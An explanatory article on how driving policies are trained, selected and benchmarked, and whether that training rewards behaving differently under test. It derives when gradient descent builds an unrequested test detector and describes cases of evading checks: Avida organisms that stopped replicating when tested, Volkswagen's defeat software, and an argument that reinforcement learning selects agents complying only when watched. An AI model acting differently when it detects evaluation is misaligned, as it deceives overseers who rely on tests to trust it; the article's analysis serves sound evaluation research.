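# Do the training methods of driving policies reward behaving differently under test?

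## How driving policies are trained, chosen and tested

A driving policy is the trained function at the core of a self-driving or driver-assistance system. It turns camera images and other sensor readings into a planned path or a control command. Older systems chained together many specialized models, such as one to find pedestrians and another to read traffic lights. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi now build "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, adds separate safety checks around its models. All developers have to evaluate a policy before the public rides with it, and they do much of this in simulators.

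Suppose a car stays two and a half seconds behind the vehicle ahead in the simulator, but less than two seconds behind on the road, at the same speed and in the same traffic. The simulated brakes may be weaker, which would make the longer gap appropriate. The rendered vehicle may look nearer than a real one would. Or training may have rewarded long gaps in the simulator, where a program counts every near miss, and the network may have learned to distinguish the simulator from the road. This last explanation requires a test cue, which is any feature of the input that distinguishes a test from ordinary driving, such as a rendering flaw or a known route. The two gap measurements alone are not enough to determine which explanation is true. Knowing what each training step optimized, and who or what did the optimizing, can at least narrow down the possibilities.

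### From fleet recording to release

Work on a policy usually starts with recordings of people driving. The company comma, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot, trained its simulator on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, or nearly five years, according to its 2026 release note *openpilot 0.11*. At this stage engineers decide which situations the policy will learn from, though no algorithm adjusts it yet. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving challenge run by the chip maker NVIDIA, added 1,400 clips to cover gaps in its data and failures of its model. If a team finds such failures in simulated tests, the test results influence the policy before its training starts.

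Behavior cloning comes next. It is supervised training to reproduce what the human drivers did, and in its simplest form it minimizes this loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i)-\hat{\tau}_i\rVert_1$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, N for the number of recorded moments, and oᵢ for the sensor input at moment i. The policy π with weights θ plans the path π_θ(oᵢ), while τ̂ᵢ is the path that the human driver took. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two paths at each point. Gradient descent changes θ in small steps to reduce L. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the network proposes several paths and only the one nearest to the human path incurs the loss, so the others are free to differ. Both versions train the policy to keep following gaps close to those that people kept,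 and neither loss includes a term for test results.

A cloned policy trains only on situations that human drivers encountered. A small steering error takes the car somewhere the recordings do not cover, and the next error may be larger. On-policy training addresses this by training the policy on situations that its own driving produces, usually in a simulator. In comma's version, the policy drives in a learned simulator with added steering errors and delays, and it trains to match the actions that the simulator's model outputs. This is still imitation, because the policy gets a target action, not a score.

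A simulator's limits can change how a policy drives even if the policy does not detect that it is being tested. Comma's earlier simulator could reproduce only small changes in speed, and *openpilot 0.11* gives this as the reason models did not reliably settle at a reasonable speed on the highway. Following distance also depends on speed control, so it could be unreliable for the same reason.

Some developers add reinforcement learning, which replaces the target action with a reward. The aim is to maximize

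$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,S}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where J is the expected total reward and 𝔼 is the average over many drives by the policy π_θ in the simulator S. Each drive runs in time steps t from 0 to T. At each step the policy is in situation sₜ, takes action aₜ and collects the reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The road appears nowhere in this formula. If r includes a payment for long gaps, the optimizer strengthens whatever produces long gaps in S, and road behavior changes only as far as the learning carries over.

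Some companies now use reinforcement learning to train driving policies. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an "inner" loop in which the driving model receives rewards and penalties in a simulator, and a second model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes a similar set-up, AlpaGym, which the company offers to outside developers with default reward functions. The *AXE* team first trained a policy by imitation and used reinforcement learning as the last step, to fine-tune it. The two-step recipe at comma has no reward stage.

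A training run saves a series of versions of the policy, called checkpoints. In checkpoint selection, an engineer or a script evaluates each checkpoint and keeps the one with the best score. This is also optimization, though it uses no gradient, and it maximizes the evaluation score. Good practice keeps the drives used for this choice separate from those used for the final test. This takes some care on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from real recordings. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the first version of NAVSIM has no standard validation split, so researchers must set aside some of the training drives for validation.

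Some planners use the test formula in training, which leaves little separation between training and selection. Kirby and colleagues train part of their network to predict the NAVSIM sub-scores of each proposed path, and the planner then takes the path with the best predicted total. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also chooses by predicted score, from a set of 1,024 path shapes combined with 256 speed profiles.

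Companies also use road experience to improve and evaluate their models. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic and rider feedback identify drives that need improvement. Engineers then extract and label the data, retrain the models, validate them in simulation and apply the company's safety framework. The post doesn't give the reward function or the rule for ranking candidate models, so it shows that simulation influences the choice of model but not which habits that choice favors. comma put its new model into the nightly test build on January 19, before the release, and tracked how often drivers let the model control their speed. These drivers were judging it in real traffic and would notice a gap that felt wrong.

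### The kinds of test and their cues

In open-loop testing, a program scores the policy's plan against a recording. In closed-loop testing, the simulator carries out the plan, and the result changes what the policy sees next. Both kinds can leave cues in the input that the policy is being tested, though these cues may not affect how it drives.

The simplest open-loop test measures the distance between the planned path and the human one. The images are real, so rendering flaws cannot reveal the test, although the dataset's particular cameras, cities and choice of scenes still could. The test's main weakness is how little it measures. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, notes that about 75% of the scenarios in the older nuScenes dataset involve trivial straight driving. A network given only the car's own motion, with no camera input, reached state-of-the-art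 errors on nuScenes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared seven planners and found no significant correlation between distance error and closed-loop score.

Log replay lets the tested car move while the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video, with traffic "completely indifferent to your actions". For example, the car behind won't react if the tested car slows abruptly. This indifference could be a cue that the car is being tested, but only over time and only for a policy that keeps receiving input.

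Game-engine simulators such as CARLA render the whole scene with computer graphics. Traffic can react and the test can run for as long as the tester likes, but the artificial textures and light, simplified sensor noise, and small set of towns are all cues that the world is simulated. *PerlAD* (2026) calls the visual difference from real images the "rendering gap" and avoids it by running reinforcement learning on an abstract description of the scene, without rendering images. This removes the visual cue from that stage of training, though unnatural traffic could still be a cue.

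Other simulators reconstruct real drives in three dimensions and render them from new positions. NVIDIA's AlpaSim can run such scenes, and the company's public challenge measures how long a policy drives in them without an at-fault incident. The images are based on a real street, so the cue is weaker near the recorded route. It should get stronger as the car leaves that route, because the new views include things the original cameras didn't record. NVIDIA contrasts the "fixed reconstruction envelope" of this method with generative models, which can generate a right turn where the recorded car went straight.

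Those generative simulators are learned world models, networks that predict the next camera frame from earlier frames and the car's action. Both comma and Waymo use them, and Waymo (2026) presents its own as a way to prepare for rare situations before they occur on the road. The typical cues that a scene is simulated are flicker, detail lost in compression, errors that build up from frame to frame, and motion that does not quite match the command. *openpilot 0.11* reports less flicker and better image quality than comma's earlier world model. This makes the cues fainter but does not show how well a network could still detect them.

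### What NAVSIM measures

NAVSIM sits between these categories. *FlowR2A* (2026) calls its simulation closed-loop, while Wang and colleagues call the benchmark open-loop. The policy receives real sensor data from one moment, with up to 1.5 seconds of history, and plans four seconds ahead. A simulated controller then follows that plan while the other road users replay their recorded motion. The policy gets no further input, so the test is open-loop by the definition above, and the policy never sees that the other road users don't react to it.

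The benchmark's main score is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}+5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}$$

- NC, no at-fault collision, is 1 for a clean run, 0.5 after hitting a static object and 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user.
- DAC, drivable area compliance, is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it leaves it.
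- TTC, time to collision, starts at 1. It drops to 0 if at any step the car, continuing at constant speed and heading, would hit something within a set time.
- C, comfort, depends on whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits.
- EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route divided by what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover, with a ceiling of 1.

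In the opening example, the car is behind a vehicle that slows down. Suppose the reference planner covers 40 meters in the four seconds. With the long gap, the car covers 32 meters, so EP is 0.8. Every other term is 1, and the score is (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.917. With the short gap, the car covers 38 meters and EP rises to 0.95, but if the car comes too close once, TTC falls to 0 and the score is (0 + 2 + 4.75)/12, or 0.563. If TTC had stayed at 1, the short gap would have scored higher than the long one, at 0.979.

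In scenes like this one, keeping the long gap scores higher on average if the short gap violates the TTC limit more than 15% of the time. This rewards a longer gap, but nothing in the formula limits the incentive to tests, so a policy that learned to keep a longer gap from real frames could do the same on the road. The next section covers what else is needed for a policy to benefit from recognizing the test.

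The formula applies to one scene at a time, and the benchmark averages the results. *S2Planner* warns against putting averaged sub-scores into the formula, which can give a different score. In the figures that Kirby and colleagues list for PDM-Closed, the averaged sub-scores give 88.3 out of 100, while the official score is 89.1.

The choice of scenes affects scores as much as the formula does. On unfiltered data, a dummy planner that just holds its speed and heading scores 79%, while human drivers score 91%. *NAVSIM* therefore drops scenes that the dummy solves and scenes where the human path scores badly. On the remaining scenes, the dummy scores 22% and humans score 95%. This filtering makes the benchmark more informative, but also makes its scenes less like ordinary driving.

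NAVSIM v2 adds more rules and a second stage with synthetic views from shifted positions. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), follow-up scenes count for more the closer they are to where the first plan ended, and their weighted score is multiplied by the first-stage score. The benchmark now contains a cue that the first version lacked, because real images go with the original position and synthetic images with a displaced car.

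### What Bench2Drive measures

Many of the same planners are also tested on *Bench2Drive*, a closed-loop benchmark that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built in response to the field's reliance on open-loop tests. It has 220 routes in CARLA, each about 150 meters long with one safety-critical event, such as a forced merge or an emergency stop. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) notes that the test towns also appear in the training data of the methods being evaluated. A policy could therefore recognize the towns as well as the graphics, and the frequency of emergencies also differs from normal traffic.

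The Driving Score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60. The benchmark averages these scores over all routes and also reports a Success Rate, the share of routes finished without an infraction.

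NAVSIM and Bench2Drive mostly rank planners alike. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners, although that is a small sample and the numbers come from different papers. The clearest exception is SafeDrive, a cautious planner with the best safety sub-scores on NAVSIM, which ranks third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for slow driving. That explanation fits poorly with their own description of the scoring, because the Bench2Drive protocol behind those rankings reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the Driving Score. Only the older CARLA protocol multiplies the score by 0.70 for each such infraction. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the CARLA protocol and 73.86 under the Bench2Drive protocol. A planner that drove too slowly because it kept a long following gap would lose points under the CARLA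 protocol, but would lose none under the Bench2Drive protocol unless it ran out of time.

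## When training gives a policy a reason to recognize a test

Here, a policy "recognizes" a test if its output changes with a test cue, which doesn't imply awareness. NAVSIM's formula can favor a long following gap, but a policy can get that score by keeping a long gap everywhere, without recognizing a test. Training rewards recognizing a test only if a policy that distinguishes the simulator from the road scores better in training than the best policy that treats them alike. A short calculation shows when this happens.

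### What a cue is worth

Suppose a developer trains one policy on a mixture of simulated and real samples, with a share q from the simulator. The cue c is 1 in the simulated samples and 0 in the real ones. In otherwise identical traffic, the best following gap by the training standard is g_S in the simulator and g_R on the road, and Δ = |g_S − g_R|. The loss is the squared difference between the policy's gap and the best gap for that setting.

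A policy that is blind to the cue has to keep the same gap g in both settings. Its average loss is

$$L(g)=q\,(g-g_S)^2+(1-q)\,(g-g_R)^2$$

This loss is lowest at the weighted average g* = q·g_S + (1−q)·g_R. That gap misses the simulator's best value by (1−q)Δ and the road's best value by qΔ, which leaves a loss of

$$L(g^*)=q(1-q)^2\Delta^2+(1-q)\,q^2\Delta^2=q(1-q)\Delta^2$$

A policy that uses the cue can keep g_S in the simulator and g_R on the road, and it then has zero loss. Using the cue therefore reduces the loss by exactly q(1−q)Δ².

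Suppose the best gap is 1.0 seconds in the simulator and 2.0 seconds on the road, and 30% of the samples are simulated. (The simulator had the longer gap in the opening example, but only the size of the difference matters.) The best blind policy keeps a gap of 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.7 seconds. This is 0.7 seconds too long in the simulator and 0.3 seconds too short on the road, so the loss is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

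Gradient descent moves a policy away from this compromise if it has any way to use the cue. Let the policy's gap be a + b·c, so that a is the gap on the road and b is the change when the cue is present. The gradient of the loss on b is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=2q\,(a+b-g_S)$$

At the blind optimum, where a is 1.7 and b is 0, the gradient on b is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. In general, its size there is 2q(1−q)Δ. Because the gradient is positive, gradient descent lowers b. With a step size of 0.1, b moves to −0.042 and the loss falls from 0.21 to 0.193. The gradient on a is zero at the blind optimum, but once b has moved, the simulated samples pull a down less, and it starts to rise towards 2.0. Training ends with a at 2.0 and b at −1.0. The policy now contains a test detector that the developer never asked for, because the detector reduces an ordinary training error.

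The incentive vanishes if q is 0 or 1, because a policy trained in only one setting doesn't have to compromise between two. It is weak near those limits. With 1% simulated data, the gradient is about 0.02, compared with a maximum of 0.5 for an even mixture. If Δ is 0, the same gap is best in both settings, so the cue is useless, however obvious it is.

The policy must also be able to detect the cue. Suppose a feature inside the network is active in a fraction h of simulated samples and a fraction f of real ones. The gradient on b is then 2q(1−q)(h−f)Δ, which is zero if the feature is equally common in both. With a faint cue, such as h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the gradient is still 0.25, and the best use of the feature lowers the loss from 0.21 to about 0.14. Better rendering therefore weakens the incentive gradually and removes it only when nothing in the input distinguishes simulated samples from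 real ones.

The behavior cloning loss in the previous section uses absolute differences, which changes the numbers but not the conclusion. With this loss, the best blind policy keeps a gap of 2.0 seconds, which is right for most samples. It has a loss of 0.3, while a policy that uses the cue still has a loss of zero.

Δ is the difference that remains after the policy has used everything else in its input, which is why the traffic must be "otherwise identical". For example, if simulated brakes are weak and the policy can infer this from how the car has just slowed down, it can adjust its gap without detecting that it is in a simulator.

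### Training in the simulator alone

A policy that trains only in a simulator can still drive differently on the road. With q at 1, the loss is (a + b − 1.0)², which is zero whenever a and b add up to 1.0. One such policy has b at 0 and keeps a 1.0-second gap everywhere. Another keeps a 2.0-second gap on the road. A third, with a at 0.2 and b at 0.8, tailgates on the road but keeps a 1.0-second gap in the simulator.

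The starting point then determines which of these policies training produces. Suppose a policy has learned a gap of 2.0 seconds from human drivers, so that a is 2.0 and b is 0, and then trains only in the simulator. The cue is always present there, so a and b receive identical gradients and fall by the same amount, to 1.5 and −0.5. The car now keeps a gap of 1.0 seconds in the simulator and 1.5 seconds on the road. Half of the reduction learned in the simulator depends on the cue, although a policy that ignored the cue would have scored just as well.

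This is evaluation-conditional behavior, because the gap changes with the cue while the traffic stays the same. Training left road behavior unconstrained but did not reward the difference. Real networks have far more than two parameters, and the learned change need not split evenly, but the example shows that a difference between test and road behavior does not prove that anything rewarded it. The same kind of gap could arise when a team imitates human driving first and finishes with reinforcement learning in a simulator, as in *AXE*.

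In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) similarly argue that when AI agents learn norms through reinforcement learning, an agent that complies only when someone might be watching looks the same, on any data training can produce, as one that always complies. This corresponds to the tie between the policies above. They go further and claim that current training is structured to select for conditional compliance.

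A tie is not enough for that stronger claim, because training then does not favor the conditional agent. For training to favor it, some episodes would have to reward a violation because the scorer missed it, and the agent would have to be able to distinguish those episodes from the rest. That is a mixture with q between 0 and 1. Each training run has to be checked for such a mixture.

Developers of driving policies can also log a car's ordinary trips and score them later. The argument seems to rule this out, since Baum and colleagues call the scoring of unobserved behavior a contradiction in terms. But if logging leaves no trace in the policy's input, the policy cannot behave differently on the logged trips.

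### Four cases that can look alike

**Suite overfitting** produces gains on a fixed set of tests that do not carry over to the road, and it does not require the policy to recognize a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from software repair. MIT Lincoln Lab ran an evolutionary program called GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted. That program would also return an empty list outside the tests. Similarly, a policy tuned on Bench2Drive's 220 short routes, each with an emergency, might learn to keep an exaggerated gap everywhere. It would keep the same gap on ordinary roads, where it would be a nuisance.

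A policy takes an **artifact shortcut** when it uses a simulator flaw that reveals the right answer. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers had accidentally presented the two in strict alternation, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed whatever had last earned a reward. In a driving simulator, a smear at the edge of the image could reveal how far the car has strayed and so how much it should steer back. On the road, the correct steering is the same, but the smear is missing. The openpilot developers have had to deal with a shortcut of this kind.

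In domain adaptation, the simulator and the road require different actions to meet the same standard. For example, if the simulated brakes are weaker, the policy must brake earlier in the simulator to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Recognizing the simulator can then improve driving on the road, because the policy no longer has to compromise between the two. Robot experiments support this. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that hiding the visual difference between simulation and reality hurt performance when the physics differed. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar effect.

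Training rewards a policy for recognizing a test only if driving is scored differently in the test than on the road. Suppose the simulator has perfect physics, but its scoring program penalizes every gap below 2.5 seconds, while the policy also trains to match road recordings of people who keep 1.8 seconds. Δ is then 0.7, and with 30% simulated data a blind policy loses about 0.10. The policy can avoid this loss by keeping the longer gap only where the program scores it.

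| Case | What the cue contributes | What would remove the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Suite overfitting | Nothing | Tests that resemble ordinary driving more closely |
| Artifact shortcut | Information about the right answer | Removing the flaw or its link to the answer |
| Domain adaptation | Information about which physics applies | Matching the simulator's physics to the road |
| Rewarded test recognition | Information about which scoring rule applies | Scoring the test and the road by the same rule |

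If the developer applied the test's scoring rule to every road trip, a policy overfitted to emergencies would still do badly in ordinary traffic, real images would still lack the smear that marks simulated ones, and real brakes would still be stronger than simulated ones. The incentive to behave differently would disappear only where it came from scoring tests and road trips differently.

One policy can have several of these reasons at once. Suppose the best simulated gap is 2.5 seconds, and correcting the brakes would lower it to 2.2, while the road data still favors 1.8. Then 0.3 seconds of the 0.7-second difference come from physics and 0.4 from scoring. The policy uses the same cue for both, so finding a simulator detector in the network does not show whether physics or scoring led the policy to learn it.

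### Ofria's digital organisms

The best-documented case of selection producing a test recognizer comes from artificial life research. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, works with Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and mutate. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) explains that each program is a string of instructions of 26 possible types, and that the programs compete for memory and processor time. They can read binary numbers from their environment and perform logical operations on them. Avida rewards some of these operations with faster execution, so a program that performs them can copy itself faster.

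Ofria wanted to know how organisms cope with high mutation rates. According to Lehman and colleagues, he had to separate the benefit of performing these tasks from robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication from getting any faster. After every mutation, the system paused and timed how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents and returned the others to the population.

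Replication rates stayed flat at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to recognize those numbers and stop replicating when they received them. They passed the test because they did not appear to replicate, and back in the population they replicated faster than their ancestors.

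Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates continued to improve. The organisms now performed the accelerating tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the task in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

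The original experiment meets all the conditions from the calculation, so it is a case of rewarded test recognition. The fixed inputs were the cue, and the organisms could read them. Both environments affected which organisms left descendants, which corresponds to q between 0 and 1. The best behavior differed between the environments only because of scoring, since the test eliminated fast replicators while the normal environment favored them.

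The two repairs also removed different conditions. Randomizing the inputs removed the cue, so organisms could no longer behave differently under test. But the two scoring rules still conflicted, and organisms evolved another way to benefit from the conflict. The squared-error calculation does not predict this, because in that calculation the best blind policy is a fixed compromise. Ofria's test was a pass-or-fail check on a single measurement, so an organism that acted at random could beat one that always did the same thing. Tracking the lineages removed the conflict by applying the rule against faster replication in the normal environment too.

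Carl Zimmer's earlier article in Discover (2005) reports that the organisms stopped processing numbers when they recognized the test, whereas Lehman and colleagues write that they stopped replicating. Either would have worked, since an organism that stops processing numbers loses its speed advantage over its parent. Both accounts come from Ofria, and neither gives the number of populations in which this happened. They are good evidence that selection can produce a test recognizer without anyone designing it, but we can't tell from them how often to expect one.

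Avida's normal environment acted directly on the organisms in every generation, whereas the road affects a driving policy only through the recordings, labels and release decisions that people feed back into development. Weak or slow feedback puts less pressure on a policy to perform well on the road at the expense of the test rule, so a policy that obeys the rule everywhere may be good enough. The pressure added by selecting among saved models depends on how many there are and how they differ.

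### Volkswagen's emissions software

Cars have behaved differently under test before, though in the best-known case people wrote the software that recognized the test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software on certain diesel cars that turned on full emissions controls only during emissions tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

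According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, supervisors realized in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would meet the stricter American emissions limits and still attract enough customers. Employees under their direction then wrote software to recognize the standard driving cycles that regulators used on a dynamometer, a stand on which a car's wheels turn while the car stays in place. The software ran the engine in one mode during a test and another on the road. By 2015 the companies had sold about 585,000 affected vehicles in the United States.

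Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, reverse-engineered the software. It tracked the distance covered and the time since the car first exceeded a set speed. It compared these with up to seven stored test profiles, each of which gave an upper and a lower limit on distance at any given time. Once the car had gone outside the limits of every profile, the software ruled out a test and switched to road mode. It stored the result in a variable with an innocent name that translates as "customer-specific acoustic condition". The researchers found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch wrote the code and that Volkswagen enabled it.

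Volkswagen's software did not have to recognize tests accurately, as long as its errors were false alarms rather than missed tests. It assumed a test was under way until something ruled it out. A false alarm on the road usually meant only that the car ran cleaner than it needed to, but Volkswagen could have lost its certificate if the software had missed a real test. General Motors used a simpler method in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Testers always left the air conditioning off, so having it on ruled out a test.

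False alarms may also have damaged some Volkswagens. Around 2012, hardware in these cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road for too long, which put stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched when they detected a test. They also added a check of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. In terms of the calculation, the engineers lowered f, the rate of false alarms, and added a new cue to keep h high.

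The incentive was of the same kind as in Ofria's experiment. Regulators scored emissions on the dynamometer, while on the road customers cared about performance, trunk space and time between services. The engineers knew both standards in advance and could write a rule for each, so they did not need a training process that mixed the two settings. Gradient descent, by contrast, strengthens a test recognizer only if the data or scores it receives make recognition useful. The condition on q therefore matters for a learned policy but not for a team of programmers.

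Whether people wrote a recognizer also affects what investigators can find. Volkswagen's had a named variable, stored distance limits and a trail of emails, and Contag and colleagues could search 926 firmware images for its structure, finding a potential defeat device in 406. A recognizer that emerged in training would be spread across a network's weights, without a label.

Even in Volkswagen's case, comparing emissions in the test and on the road was not enough to show that the cars were detecting the test. In 2014, a West Virginia University study found that two of three diesel cars emitted far more on the road than on the dynamometer. Volkswagen employees told California's air regulator that driving patterns and technical issues caused the difference. Those explanations were false, but the two measurements could not rule them out. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and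 told the regulator that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. The employee could reveal this because people at the company had written the function that did it. If training had produced the function instead, Volkswagen's own engineers might have had no more evidence than the regulator did.

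## Behavior cloning from fleet recordings

Behavior cloning is unlikely to produce a hidden test mode, because the loss it minimizes contains no test result. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) define the best weights as those that bring the policy's actions closest to the expert's. The benchmark score is a separate function, which they apply only to the trained policy. They also decided when to stop training by measuring imitation error on two hours of held-out driving.

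For the cloning loss given earlier, one step of gradient descent is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i)-\hat{\tau}_i\rVert_1$$

where η is the step size and ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Everything on the right comes from the recordings or the current weights. If the developer rewrote the simulator's scoring program to favor short following gaps over long ones, every step would stay the same, and so would the finished policy. Cloning may still raise the test score, since competent human drivers score well, but the score has no influence on what the policy learns.

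The loss rewards the policy for using any input that helps predict what the human driver did. That can include a test cue, if the cue correlates with a particular way of driving in the recordings. This correlation might arise because people drive more carefully when they are observed, or because of how engineers choose which recordings to keep.

### Drivers under observation

A developer's recordings can come from its own test vehicles as well as from customers. Test drivers know that the company will review their driving, and they often drive on fixed routes or closed proving grounds. Suppose they stay 2.4 seconds behind the car ahead where customers stay 1.8 seconds behind, and the camera images reveal which group is driving. The policy with the lowest loss then keeps a gap of 2.4 seconds when the images show signs of a test drive and 1.8 seconds otherwise. If the company later evaluates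 the policy on the same routes, it will see the more careful driving.

This would be evaluation-conditional behavior, but training would not have rewarded the policy for recognizing tests. The cue is useful because the two groups of people drove differently. The policy is trained to match the human in both cases, so scoring tests and road trips by the same rule would not remove the difference, but recording both groups on the same roads with the same equipment might.

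The cue also has to be present in the policy's input. A forward-facing camera does not show an experimenter in the passenger seat. If nothing else in the input marks the observed drives, the policy has to keep the same gap in observed and unobserved drives. When the loss uses absolute differences, the best gap is the median of the recorded gaps, which is still 1.8 seconds if a tenth of the recordings come from test drivers. An unusual camera position, the empty lanes of a proving ground or the landmarks along a test route would be visible in the recordings, so these cues could matter.

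The measured effects of observation on drivers are small, and Carsten, Kircher and Jamson (2013), in *Vehicle-based studies of driving in the real world*, call the evidence "limited and conflicting". They cite a 1999 study in which people drove about 2 km/h slower on average with an experimenter in the car, and also cornered and changed speed more gently. A 2004 study of car drivers and a 1967 study of moped riders found no such change. They add that people who receive a special test vehicle may not drive it as they would their own.

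Cameras may affect how people drive less than a person in the car does. The 100-Car study, which collected a year of everyday driving in the United States, recorded participants breaking traffic laws, and they appeared to get used to the equipment in less than an hour. Outside driving research, *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and estimated that 15% of participants changed their behavior because of a camera (95% confidence interval 8% to 23%). The estimate relies on self-reports, and the studies had a high risk of bias.

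Monitoring could have a larger effect when someone acts on the results. According to *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents*, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that teenagers with monitoring devices in their cars drove less riskily than unsupervised teenagers. Some of these systems report incidents to parents. An employer that reviews its test drivers' recordings has similar influence over them, and can also instruct them to follow the rules strictly.

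No published study appears to compare professional test drivers with customers on the same roads, so the size of the difference that cloning could copy is unknown. The 2 km/h effect would give a policy only a weak incentive to use the cue. If a tenth of the recordings came from observed drivers, using the cue would reduce the policy's mean squared speed error by 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36. If drivers' speeds on the same stretch of road otherwise have a standard deviation of 5 km/h, and so a variance of 25, the cue accounts for about 1.4% of the total variance. A large network could learn it, but speed limits and traffic would explain far more of the variation in speed.

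### Copying the effect instead of the cause

Recordings can also mislead a policy even if the drivers behaved the same whether or not they were observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes policies that mistake something accompanying the expert's action for its cause. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, the policy can learn to brake whenever the light is on, without using the view of the road.

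A policy that brakes only when the car's own brake light is on can do very well on recordings. Suppose that in one minute of video, at ten frames a second, the driver brakes once, for three seconds, behind a slowing vehicle. If the light follows the pedal by one frame, the policy is wrong on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, but matches the driver on the other 598 of 600 frames. On the road, the policy controls the brake. Because the light is off, the policy doesn't brake, which keeps the light off, and the car hits the vehicle ahead.

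Covering the dashboard helps only if the policy can't get the same information elsewhere. A policy that receives several past frames can infer from the car's recent motion that the driver was already braking, and predict more braking. That prediction is usually right in a recording because people hold the brake for many frames in a row, so the policy again never learns when to start braking.

The resulting policy follows the same rule in an open-loop test and on the road, but it passes the test and fails on the road. In the recording, the human's braking turns on the light, while on the road only the policy's own braking can. The gap between the two results is therefore not evidence of a test detector, even though a policy that recognized tests might show the same gap.

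De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the input of policies for control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it, although their error on held-out demonstrations was close to zero. In Pong, the policy with the symbol had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the policy without it, but played worse.

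They also reproduce earlier results from driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy with access to the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one without (0.83 against 0.99), but it drove about half as far, needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, so their exact ratio means little, but the policy with the higher prediction error did better on every measure of actual driving.

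One remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose brings back a score. They train a single network that can work with any subset of its input factors, so ten factors give 1,024 possible policies. They then either ask an expert what to do in situations where these policies disagree, or run the policies and prefer the subsets that earn the most reward. The second method needs no expert, and it should quickly reject the brake light as an input, because a policy that relies on the light crashes. But if the trial runs take place in a simulator, simulated reward determines which inputs the policy uses, and the guarantee from the cloning loss no longer holds.

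### What later work found

Codevilla and colleagues found a related failure in the CARLA simulator, where their policies imitated a programmed expert. In the recordings, a car that has stopped is usually still stopped a moment later. Policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some stopped and never restarted. The share of runs that failed this way rose with the number of training hours. On most of their tests, 10 hours of demonstrations gave better results than 100.

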